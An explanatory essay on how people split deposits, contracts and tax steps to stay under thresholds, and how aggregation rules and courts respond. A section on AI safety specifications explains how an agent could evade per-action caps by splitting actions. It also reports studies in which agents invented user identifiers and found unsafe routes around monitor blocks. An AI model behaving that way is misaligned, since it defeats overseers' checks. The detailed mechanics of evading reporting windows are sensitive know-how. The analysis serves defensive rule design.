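# Structuring, salami tactics and aggregation rules against stepwise evasion

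## How permitted acts add up to a prohibited result

Structuring means dividing a transaction so that no part triggers a legal duty that the whole would trigger. In the best-known case, some bank customers split large cash deposits into smaller ones because many countries require banks to report large cash transactions to the authorities. Similarly, a government uses *salami tactics* against another state when it makes a large gain through steps that are each too small to provoke a full response. Tax planners, public contractors, corporate raiders and computer intruders have all used similar methods. Each of these fields has a *threshold*, a size or count at which a duty, a review or a prohibition begins, and officials or machines apply it to one act at a time.

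The usual remedy is an *aggregation rule*, which adds several acts together and tests the total against the threshold. Most of the legal and technical dispute is about which acts to include.

### Three deposits of $9,000

A US bank must report a cash transaction of more than $10,000. A customer who deposits $27,000 in cash at once therefore triggers a report, but three deposits of $9,000 trigger none if the bank considers each one separately. More generally, if a customer can deposit up to a threshold *T* without a report, then *n* deposits can move up to *nT*, and the number of deposits needed is the total divided by *T*, rounded up. For $27,000, that is three deposits at a threshold of $10,000 and six at $5,000. The US Treasury is considering raising the threshold to reduce the burden on small banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*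 (2026), but a higher threshold would change only the number of deposits needed.

The US counting rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several currency transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Four versions of the $27,000 example show how each phrase affects whether the rule applies.

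A customer deposits $9,000 in cash at each of three branches on Monday. The bank must combine deposits across all its domestic branches, so if it knows that these belong together, it reports a total of $27,000. But the total depends on what the rule is written to count. It counts only currency, so a cheque adds nothing, and it totals deposits and withdrawals separately. A customer who deposits $9,000 in cash and withdraws $9,000 in cash on the same day has moved $18,000 but stays under the limit on both totals.

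Now suppose the customer makes the deposits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. No day's total passes $10,000, so the daily totals don't trigger a report. The period over which past acts count together is the *lookback window*, and anyone who knows its length can work around it. With a one-day window, a customer can deposit $9,000 every business day, or $45,000 a week, without triggering a report. A longer window forces the customer to move the money more slowly but doesn't prevent the evasion.

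When the window starts and ends matters as well as its length. US banks treat money that arrives at night or over a weekend as if it had arrived on the next business day, so deposits on Friday night, Saturday and Monday morning all count as Monday's. A deposit on Monday afternoon and another on Tuesday morning are counted separately. The Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Regulations* (2002) instead combine cash amounts that arrive "within 24 consecutive hours". Read literally, that rule combines the Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning deposits but excludes the Monday morning deposit from the weekend group. The Canadian duty also begins at exactly C$10,000, while the American one begins just above US$10,000.

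A customer deposits $9,000 at a bank on Monday, and two friends deposit $9,000 each the same day. Whether the three deposits count as one person's depends on the *attribution rule*. In the US, the bank adds the friends' deposits to the customer's if it knows that the friends are acting on the customer's behalf. Canada combines deposits on any of three grounds: the same person made them, they were made on behalf of the same person, or they are for the same beneficiary. Under the third ground, the bank doesn't need to know of any arrangement among the three people if it knows that the money is for the same beneficiary.

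Canadian banks must also take reasonable measures to find out whether a depositor is acting for somebody else. As the regulations are worded, however, this duty applies only when a bank receives $10,000 or more. A single deposit of $9,000 does not trigger it, so splitting a larger sum into such deposits also avoids the inquiry that would expose the split.

Multiple accounts raise the same issue as multiple people. In one ruling, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the US reporting rules, considered whether a bank must add up same-day cash deposits into one customer's several accounts, including $9,000 for a wholesale food business. Its analysis starts from the regulation's test, which refers to persons and doesn't mention accounts.

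A customer deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on Monday. Each bank correctly adds up the deposits across its own branches and gets $9,000, so none of them has a record of the $27,000 total.

In another ruling, FinCEN considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of one licensed money-transfer company on the same day, for the same recipient, including $7,000 to the second agent. Neither agent knew of the other transaction, but the company knew of both. FinCEN focused on what the financial institution knows, so the agents' ignorance does not settle the matter. By contrast, three separate banks have no common institution whose knowledge could count.

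Without such a common record, the evidence that the deposits belong together has to come from the deposits themselves. A *linking test* specifies what evidence is enough. EU law treats transactions as linked if they have a similar origin, destination and purpose, or share another relevant characteristic. They must also fall within a set period, but the definition does not specify its length. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) proposed criteria for applying the definition in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), citing concern about criminals who operate just below a threshold. But some of the criteria apply only to information that a firm has or should have, and the firm need not ask the customer for more. Three banks could therefore each apply the test correctly without linking any of the deposits.

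### Purpose, and a broader rule behind the count

The US count is the same whatever the customer's reason for dividing the money. If a restaurant banks its lunch takings at three o'clock and its dinner takings the next morning, its deposits are added up in the same way as a drug dealer's. This makes the rule easy to apply, since software can do the adding, but also easy to plan around.

Lawmakers can add a prohibition based on the person's purpose. US law makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid the report, and a crime defined this way can cover deposits split across three days or three banks, which the count leaves out. However, a prosecutor has to prove what the customer was trying to do.

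Rule-makers can also back up a precise rule with a broadly worded one. The clearest examples are the *general anti-avoidance rules* in tax law, which deny the benefit of arrangements that meet the letter of the tax rules but defeat their purpose. AMLA's draft takes a milder approach. Its general definition of linked transactions prevails over its list of criteria, so transactions that meet one of the criteria are not automatically linked, and transactions that meet none may still be linked. This makes it risky for a launderer to design a scheme around the list, but it also prevents an honest firm from relying on the list to know that it has complied. This loss of certainty is the usual objection to broad rules.

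### Two errors

An aggregation rule can miss a divided act or combine innocent ones, and changes that reduce one error tend to increase the other. Suppose one customer splits a cash deposit into payments of $9,000 on three successive days, while a grocer deposits $4,000 in cash every business day. With a one-day window, neither is reported. With a two-day window, the splitter's total is $18,000 and the grocer's is $8,000, so only the splitter is reported.

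The splitter then moves the deposits to Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so no two-day total exceeds $9,000. If the authorities switch to a three-day window, they catch the splitter again, at $18,000, but the grocer's total rises to $12,000 and the bank must report both. The splitter can then deposit $4,000 a day instead and finish on the seventh day. Those deposits look just like the grocer's, so the bank can't tell the two apart with any window or threshold and would need to know where the money came from.

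Canada's regulations reflect some of this trade-off. For incoming electronic transfers and for virtual currency, the rule that adds together transactions with the same beneficiary does not apply when that beneficiary is a public body, a large listed company or a pension fund administrator. Presumably the drafters saw that thousands of unrelated people pay the tax office on the same day. The exemption avoids combining many unrelated payments, but it also means that deliberately split payments to these beneficiaries are not combined under this rule.

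How much each error matters depends on what follows from a positive result. A needless currency report gives a bank some extra paperwork, and many such reports become a substantial burden. AMLA declined to propose further lower thresholds because it had no conclusive information to justify the burden on firms and customers. A needless prosecution is far worse, so a window that is tolerable for a reporting duty may be much too wide for a crime, even when the acts are the same.

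### The same weakness in a safety specification

Some AI researchers want to replace testing, or at least supplement it, with mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about. A *safety specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

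A specification can have the same defect as the $10,000 threshold. If it caps the measured harm of each action at *c*, a system that takes *n* actions can cause harm of up to *nc*, and the verifier will still certify it as safe because every action meets the specification. For example, an AI agent that may make payments of up to $10,000 without human approval can pay out $27,000 in three payments, each within the limit.

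*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example close to this form, in which a system verifies that the risk of harmful use of a given DNA sequence stays below a set bound. If the system checks each order separately, the result depends on how buyers divide their orders. The accompanying specification more broadly covers any sequence that could be used in producing a pathogen, but the world model would have to include the other orders for the specification to apply to divided orders.

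The framework lets designers check actions together, so limiting each action separately is a design choice. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to a whole *policy* together with a world model, where a policy is a rule that chooses actions based on all past observations and actions. A specification can therefore include a running total, but someone still has to decide what counts toward it and when it resets to zero.

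That last decision also affects another of their suggestions, which is to make verification easier by letting an operator deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If the permitted total resets with each deployment, the system can stay under the limit each time while exceeding it overall, as a depositor can by spreading cash deposits over several business days.

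Uncertainty also accumulates over steps. In a simple case, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, so a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps and about 37% over a thousand. The true probability may be much higher, but a small error allowance per step can add up to a large one over the whole run.

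Permitted acts can add up to a prohibited result without bad intent. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi et al., 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an agent that schedules traffic on a 5G mobile network gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, but together they cause the network to miss its mandated recovery time. In the other, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each of them justified, that together violate a rule on aggregate observation time. These examples show why the purpose test used in banking carries over badly to agents. There may be no evasive purpose to find, in which case the rule must rely on the cumulative total alone.

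Current safeguards are mostly built for single steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents based on large language models and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors, programs that watch an agent and step in when it breaks a rule, cover only single steps or short horizons. The verified systems in the review handled between 5 and 30 actions. Agent-C is a partial exception because it enforces rules about sequences of actions, though such rules are not the same as a cap on a total. In its own evaluation, it raised the compliance of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%.

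In one study in the review, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers and found other unsafe routes around the blocks. The study is only indirect evidence on aggregation, because going around a block is different from dividing an act into permitted pieces, but it does count against the assumption that a task is safe if each of its steps is safe.

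### What different kinds of evidence can show

Court decisions show what a prosecutor or tax authority must prove before a judge will treat separate acts as one, and they usually set out the facts in detail. They cover only cases that somebody noticed and chose to contest, so they do not show how many divided acts went undetected.

In statistical studies, an excess of contracts or mergers just below a threshold, which economists call *bunching*, is a sign that people are responding to the threshold, even when researchers cannot tell which contracts officials split or why. No court or bank adds up territorial seizures, but historians and political scientists can use historical data to study how often small gains lasted and how the other side reacted, though the cases are few and unlike one another.

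In intrusion detection experiments, researchers run slow or divided attacks against a *monitor*, here a program that watches computer activity and raises an alarm. Because they know which acts belong to an attack, they can count both missed attacks and false alarms, but only for the attacks they thought to try. The same is true of experiments with AI agents. A proof covers every sequence of actions its model allows, including those nobody has thought of, but it cannot show that the designer measured the right harm or knew that two accounts belonged to the same person.

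## Prosecutions for splitting cash deposits

US law addresses split cash deposits through a one-day counting rule, which binds banks, and a criminal offence, which applies to the customer. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, usually cited as section 5324, makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. Treasury regulations define structuring to cover cash in any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days.

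The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The $100,000 threshold is itself an aggregation rule, because it applies to the total over the period rather than to any single transaction.

### Why the count was not enough

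Congress authorised the cash reports in 1970. The law allowed the Treasury to require them from customers as well as banks, but the Treasury required them only from banks, so a customer who split a deposit had broken no reporting duty of their own. Prosecutors tried using two general criminal laws against these customers, one against concealing facts from the government by a trick or scheme and one against causing another person to do what would be an offence.

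Judges disagreed about whether those laws applied. In 1983 the Eleventh Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts, allowed charges against a man who had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's cheques, using several names. In 1985 the First Circuit ruled against such charges in *United States v. Anzalone*. The defendant had bought three cheques totalling more than $25,000 on 13 November 1980 and nine more totalling $75,000 by 1 December. None was for more than $10,000. A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists decisions from the Seventh, Eighth and Ninth Circuits agreeing with *Anzalone*.

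Congress added section 5324 in 1986 to close this gap. The Senate committee's report gave an example that both sides later discussed in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). A person who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days, is liable only if the aim is to prevent a report. Someone who splits $2,000 into four payments of $500 is not liable, because the bank would not have had to report the full $2,000.

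### Reports based on suspicion

A ban on splitting deposits over several days is hard to enforce if the government has no record of them. Banks supply that record through suspicious activity reports. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a bank must file one when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. The bank must also have systems that look for such transactions across several days, but FinCEN declined to prescribe one set of parameters for every bank. Unlike the counting rule, which uses a fixed time window and sum, this duty requires a judgement about the customer.

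Banks can mistake innocent deposits for structuring, and they can also miss real structuring. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US regulators use to examine banks, says a bank should look at the account's history before concluding that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. Even so, structuring is among the suspected crimes that banks report most often.

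In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and four other financial regulators told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, and that banks need not document a decision not to file one. The regulators presented this as a clarification of existing law, and FinCEN (2025) quoted a Treasury official who wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". The guidance should spare some shopkeepers a report, but a bank may have no evidence against a careful splitter except the amounts, and so may not have to report him.

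### What the customer must know

Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino provided a limousine and sent an employee with him, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way. A jury convicted him after the trial judge told jurors that the government did not have to prove he knew structuring was illegal.

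The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At that time, the penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the ban. Section 5324 already required a purpose to evade the report, so Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that "willfully" had to require something more, namely knowledge that the splitting was unlawful.

Ginsburg also denied that splitting is obviously wrong. She gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she knows the tax authority can see the reports and she wants to reduce her risk of an audit. Other people split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide money from a former spouse. Some splitting is plainly legal. The Court had said in 1873 that a debtor could avoid an 1862 stamp tax on cheques of $20 or more by writing two cheques for $10.

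Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the tax comparison failed. Tax law has many annual limits, and legislators expect people to plan around them, but splitting a deposit deprives the government of all the information the report exists to provide. Blackmun also thought that anyone who knows about the report and sets out to defeat it has had fair warning. He predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from conduct.

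The ruling disrupted cases already under way. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an entry in its manual for prosecutors, investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was a crime, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Convicted defendants also petitioned the courts to undo their convictions. This doesn't settle who was right about later cases, because investigators could have started collecting such evidence, and Congress soon removed the willfulness requirement for section 5324, effective 23 September 1994.

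A prosecutor must now prove that the customer structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and meant to prevent a report. Ignorance of the ban on structuring is no defence. Ginsburg's shopkeeper could therefore be prosecuted. The government's lawyer had conceded this, unless she had a special exemption, on the reading Congress later adopted. Blackmun was less sure, since a person with genuine business reasons for frequent deposits isn't evading anything. But the shopkeeper in Ginsburg's example split her deposits to avoid the report.

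### One scheme or ten deposits

Even when prosecutors prove purpose, courts must still decide what counts as one crime. In November 1987, Ronald and Betty Davenport had about $100,000 in cash. Between the 5th and the 19th, they deposited $81,500 of it at branches of two banks in ten deposits, each under $10,000. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy, with structuring the whole sum, and with ten further violations, one for each deposit.

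In *United States v. Davenport*, Judge Richard Posner (1991) threw out the ten further counts. Section 5324 forbids structuring a transaction, and he took the transaction to be the receipt and deposit of the $100,000. On the government's view, someone who split $10,000 into 100 deposits would be ten times as guilty as someone who split it into ten. More deposits might make the scheme more dangerous, since a bank is less likely to add up small amounts, but Posner found it equally plausible that they make it easier to detect, because they leave more paper. The couple kept their twelve-month sentences, which the trial judge had not based on the extra counts. Judge Moore recounted that the Tenth Circuit later followed the same reasoning when it vacated one of two counts against David Dashney.

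This reading links the deposits because they came from the same cash, so it needs no lookback window. The Davenports had argued that they merely avoided the report, because banks had no duty to combine deposits made on different days. Posner answered that they had mistaken the one-day rule for a "safe haven". In *United States v. Paul* (1994), Judge Eschbach rejected the same argument from Casey Lee Paul, a Florida builder. Paul had exchanged a $74,500 cheque for eight smaller ones, six of them for $9,800 each, and turned those six into cash or gold over several days.

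Deposits are easy to link when they come from a single hoard of cash, but a shop may never have one. Its takings arrive every day, and the owner may deposit them in pieces without ever holding more than $10,000 at once. The regulatory definition of structuring includes breaking up a single sum of more than $10,000 but isn't limited to it. A case against a shop therefore depends more on the owner's purpose.

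### Fifteen deposits by a limousine company's owner

FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes a prosecution in which that purpose became evident at the bank. Over five months in 2007, the owner of an East Coast limousine business deposited about $140,000 in cash into his personal account and his company's account at a local bank. He made about 15 deposits, averaging a little over $9,000. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900, and none reached $10,000.

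On one visit the owner handed a teller two stacks of $10,000, one for each account. Because the total was $20,000, the teller began to prepare a report. The owner then took $100 off each stack. The remaining $19,800 was still reportable, and in the end he deposited only $9,900. In 2009 a federal judge convicted him on a count that covered this episode and acquitted him on another. Prosecutors did not allege that the money came from crime, although his assistant told investigators that the business did not bring in that kind of cash.

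Months of deposits just under $10,000 suggest structuring, but the episode with the teller is much stronger evidence because it shows that the owner knew about the report and acted to prevent it. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a conviction that likewise rested on two transactions on a single day, although the defendant had made transactions ranging from $5,000 to nearly $10,000 over several weeks. Betty Davenport, herself a bank teller, admitted to a tax agent that the couple had split the cash to avoid a report. Paul explained his method to a detective investigating the theft of his van, which had held $85,000 in gold, silver and cash.

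Court decisions, including these, don't show how much splitting goes undetected. The tax authority noticed the Davenports because they used several branches of one bank on the same day, and the bank added up the deposits and reported them. A more careful splitter who made one deposit a day and told nobody why might never appear in a court record. Investigators also choose which cases to pursue. In 2018 TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general that audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that IRS criminal investigators had accepted fewer than half of the cases that the agency's programme for enforcing the reporting law had referred to them.

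### Forfeiture without a trial

The government can also take structured money through *civil forfeiture*, a legal action against the property that requires no criminal conviction. Investigators can seize the money with a warrant based on probable cause, but the government must show that a violation is more likely than not in order to keep it. If the owner does not fight the case, no judge hears both sides on whether the deposits were split to evade the reporting requirement.

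TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined how the IRS had used this power. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 from 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. They dropped five that did not fit and could not classify another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for any other illegal activity. Even if all 23 unclassified cases had involved crime, the share would be 84%. This does not prove that the owners were innocent, and investigators had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

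The investigators had relied mainly on patterns of transactions. TIGTA obtained the warrant application or a similar document for 235 cases. Of these, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. In 37%, the bank had already reported same-day transactions totalling more than $10,000, generally without the customer's knowledge, so the counting rule was producing leads for enforcing section 5324. But 29% also included single transactions above $10,000, which would not be expected from someone trying to avoid a report. Only six documents used evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure.

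Most owners whom agents interviewed gave answers that supported the charge. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping amounts below $10,000. But in 54 interviews, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could hold or carry. In 43 of these, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation. Only one of the 252 owners took the case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

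The audit therefore found two problems. Some owners may not have intended to evade the report. Many others probably did, but were hiding lawful money, while the forfeiture programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources. He was right about the offence, which requires only a purpose to evade the report.

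The financial incentives were also poor, because agencies that helped with a case could request up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015, officials had approved paying other agencies $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases since fiscal year 2012.

In October 2014, before TIGTA reported, the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. Because the IRS could reverse its own policy, members of Congress wanted a statutory limit. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that they reintroduced a bill for one in April 2017.

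Congress enacted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal a different crime. An owner can also demand a prompt court hearing after a seizure. The Act did not change the offence, so a person who splits lawfully earned cash to avoid a report can still go to prison.

### The threshold in late 2026

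The Treasury set the cash reporting threshold at $10,000 in the 1970s and it has not changed, so inflation has pushed many more ordinary transactions over it. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that $10,000 once bought two Corvettes and argues that officials have published no data to justify keeping the threshold there.

Pressure to raise the reporting thresholds grew during 2026. In June, House Republicans asked FinCEN to raise them for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In their letter, they put the yearly cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both reports, at $59 billion across the financial sector. In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers of both parties that the Treasury might act, according to Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*,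 but FinCEN had left the change out of a related rule proposal. By September, the Treasury was also considering whether to factor in how long a bank has known a customer, PYMNTS reported. That could spare established shops, but it would also give launderers a reason to recruit long-standing customers to make deposits for them.

Section 5324 has no dollar threshold of its own for what counts as structuring, so any increase in the reporting threshold would apply to it automatically. If banks had to report only cash transactions above $20,000, the limousine owner could have deposited his two stacks without a report and would have had no reason to remove any cash from them.

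FinCEN requires some money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). Section 5324 also covers splitting transactions to evade such local orders. A customer there who divides $9,900 into ten payments of $990 to avoid a report therefore commits the same crime, even though the total would not trigger a cash report at an ordinary bank.

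## Court decisions that join the steps of a tax scheme

Judge Posner could treat the Davenports' ten deposits as one transaction because the money all came from one pile of cash. Judges in tax cases often have no such common source to rely on. A scheme may consist of a merger, a share sale and a loan, months apart and between different companies, each meeting the tax rules that apply to it. To decide whether such steps count as one transaction, US judges use the *step-transaction doctrine*, a linking test they developed case by case.

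### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and took the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for $133,333.33.

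The law allowed shareholders to receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, which it defined to include a transfer of assets to a company that the same shareholders controlled. Gregory therefore reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88 on the sale.

In the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Justice George Sutherland accepted that Gregory had followed the definition of a reorganisation and that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But he ruled against her because Congress had meant the reorganisation of a business, and Averill never did any business. Taken together, the steps had only moved some shares from a company to its owner, so the tax authority could treat the full sale price as a dividend.

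Sutherland did not say how to tell which steps belong together, and he hardly needed to, because the company in that case existed for only six days. *Attacking Tax Shelters* (Grossberg, 2018) describes another early case, *Court Holding* (1945), in which the evidence was nearly as plain. A married couple's company had orally agreed to sell its apartment building to the tenants when its lawyer realised that the company would owe a large tax. The company transferred the building to the couple, who sold it to the same buyers and credited them with the $1,000 they had already paid the company. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had made the sale.

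Joining two steps can change the tax a great deal. In Grossberg's example, George owns property that cost him $10 and is now worth $100. He transfers it to a new company for all 100 of its shares, and ten days later he sells 40 of them to Isabella for $40. US law postpones the tax on such a transfer if the owner holds at least 80% of the company afterwards.

If judges look at the transfer alone, George owns 100% and owes no tax on it, only on his $36 gain from the 40 shares, which cost him $4. If they join the steps, he ends up with 60% and owes tax on the whole $90 gain. Judges apply the same 80% threshold in both cases but measure his holding at different times.

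### Three tests

Under the *binding-commitment test*, judges join the steps only if, when the first step was taken, someone was already legally obliged to take the later ones. George's steps would count as one if he had already signed a contract to sell to Isabella, but not if he merely expected to.

This test comes from the Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone was moving its business in Oregon, Washington and Idaho into a new company, Northwest. Shareholders could receive Northwest stock tax-free only if Pacific distributed at least 80% of it. In 1961 Pacific gave them rights to buy about 57% of the stock at $16 a share, and in 1963 it offered them the remaining 43%. The Gordons bought 256 shares in 1961, when the market price averaged $26. They relied on the two offerings together passing the 80% threshold, so an aggregation rule would have helped them reach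 a threshold rather than stopped them from staying below one.

The Supreme Court refused to add the offerings together. In 1961 Pacific had said only that it expected to offer the rest within about three years. The Court reasoned that because people pay income tax year by year, the tax on the first offering could not depend on a later event that might not happen.

That gives taxpayers certainty, but anyone planning two steps can avoid the test by not signing a contract for the second. The Court of Claims addressed this problem in *King Enterprises Inc. v. United States* (1969). Minute Maid agreed in September 1959 to buy Tenco, an instant-coffee producer, for $3 million in cash, $2.55 million in promissory notes and about $5.8 million in stock. The following spring it merged Tenco into itself. King, one of Tenco's shareholders, argued that the purchase and the merger were a single reorganisation,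 so it owed no immediate tax on the stock. The government replied that Minute Maid had never committed itself to the merger.

The Court of Claims held that the doctrine would be a "dead letter" if it covered only steps that the parties had to take, and it read *Gordon* as a rule for one kind of stock distribution. It described two broader tests. Under the *end-result test*, judges join steps that the parties intended from the outset as a means to a particular result. Under the *interdependence test*, they join steps if the legal arrangements made in one would have been pointless without the others.

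These tests can give different answers. Suppose George set up a company intending to sell shares in it to Isabella, but would have set it up anyway because he needed it to run a business. His intention favours joining the steps under the end-result test, but the company's usefulness without the sale counts against joining them under the interdependence test.

King won on the end-result test, although no record from before the purchase stated a plan to merge Tenco. Minute Maid's general counsel and president had already discussed merging the company's subsidiaries, and a merger would save about $50,000 in duplicate costs and bring tax advantages. The official who heard the evidence did not believe that experienced executives had overlooked all this, and he chose to "lean heavily on the logic of tell-tale facts" rather than on their testimony.

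### Two McDonald's mergers

The Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982) and the Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987) concern very similar deals, but the courts reached opposite results. In both, the owners of a group of franchised restaurants merged their companies into McDonald's in exchange for McDonald's shares and sold most of them within nine months.

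The tax depended on *continuity of interest*, a requirement that the sellers in a tax-free merger keep a substantial stake in the combined business. Owners who swap one company's shares for another's can defer tax until they sell because they have only changed the form of their investment. That reason doesn't apply to owners who cash out, so the judges had to decide whether the later share sale was part of the merger.

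In the earlier deal the sellers, known as the Garb-Stern group, wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares so that it could use a particular accounting method. As a compromise, the group took 361,235 shares on 1 April 1973, with the right to include them in a public offering that McDonald's planned for June. The share price then fell from $60 to $52 in two weeks, and McDonald's postponed the offering. On 3 October the group sold nearly all its shares for more than $71 each, though it had no contractual duty to sell.

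McDonald's subsidiaries, not the IRS, asked the court to join the steps. They wanted the deal treated as a taxable purchase so that they could calculate depreciation on the restaurants from the price McDonald's had paid. In a tax-free merger, they would have to use the sellers' older, lower cost. The IRS insisted that the deal was a merger and demanded another $566,403.

Applied literally, the binding-commitment test keeps these steps separate. The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, found that the group was determined to sell its shares but ruled for the IRS because the group was free to keep them. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit applied the interdependence test. It asked whether the merger would have gone ahead without assurances that the group could sell its shares, and answered "certainly no".

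The end-result test also supported joining the steps, since the group had wanted cash throughout and did not try to withdraw from the June offering even as the price fell. The Seventh Circuit joined the steps and thought the facts satisfied even the binding-commitment test in spirit. Its reasoning shows how far judges can stretch a test that is supposed to provide certainty.

On 15 May 1975, Jack Penrod and three relatives merged the companies that ran their 16 Florida McDonald's restaurants into McDonald's. On 12 January 1976, they sold about 90% of the shares they had received. This time the IRS wanted to treat the merger and the sale as steps of one transaction, because the family would then have owed tax on the merger immediately. It pointed out that Jack had incorporated a rival fast-food chain, Wuv's, the day after the merger, and argued that he had always meant to sell.

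Judge Simpson of the Tax Court compared that theory with what the family had done. McDonald's had proposed the merger, and Jack never asked for cash. From mid-August the family could have demanded a public sale of their shares, but they waited until November, when the price had risen from about $44 to $58. In October Jack arranged a $2 million loan for himself and Wuv's, and his representative told the bank that Jack would keep about $2 million of McDonald's stock as collateral. His relatives stayed at McDonald's hoping for franchises of their own, but later left or were fired.

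Simpson concluded that the family had not decided to sell until after the merger, so neither the end-result test nor the interdependence test applied. The family had also made no binding commitment to sell, but he did not decide whether that alone would have kept the steps separate.

In both cases the judges had to deal with *Heintz*, a Tax Court decision from 1955. The owners of a wartime arms maker had sold it for cash and preferred shares after the buyers' representatives promised that the shares would be sold in a public offering within 30 days. The 35-page contract did not mention the promise, but the Tax Court still joined the steps.

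| Case | Time between steps | Evidence about the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heintz* | 5 months | Buyers' representatives promised that the sellers could soon dispose of their shares | Joined |
| *McDonald's* | 6 months | Sellers wanted cash and negotiated a way to sell | Joined |
| *King Enterprises* | 8 months | Buyer's officers had already discussed merging subsidiaries | Joined |
| *Penrod* | 8 months | Sellers never asked for cash and at first meant to keep a large holding | Separate |
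| *Gordon* | 20 months | Company expected to make a second offering but did not promise one | Separate |

The time between steps did not reliably predict whether courts would join them in these cases. The court joined steps eight months apart in *King Enterprises*, but steps with the same gap were kept separate in *Penrod*. Grossberg cites one case in which judges joined events five years apart and another in which they refused to join events 30 minutes apart. A short gap can be evidence of a plan, but the tests have no fixed lookback window. Waiting is therefore not enough to keep a taxpayer's steps separate, whereas it is enough to keep cash deposits from being added together under the one-day counting rule.

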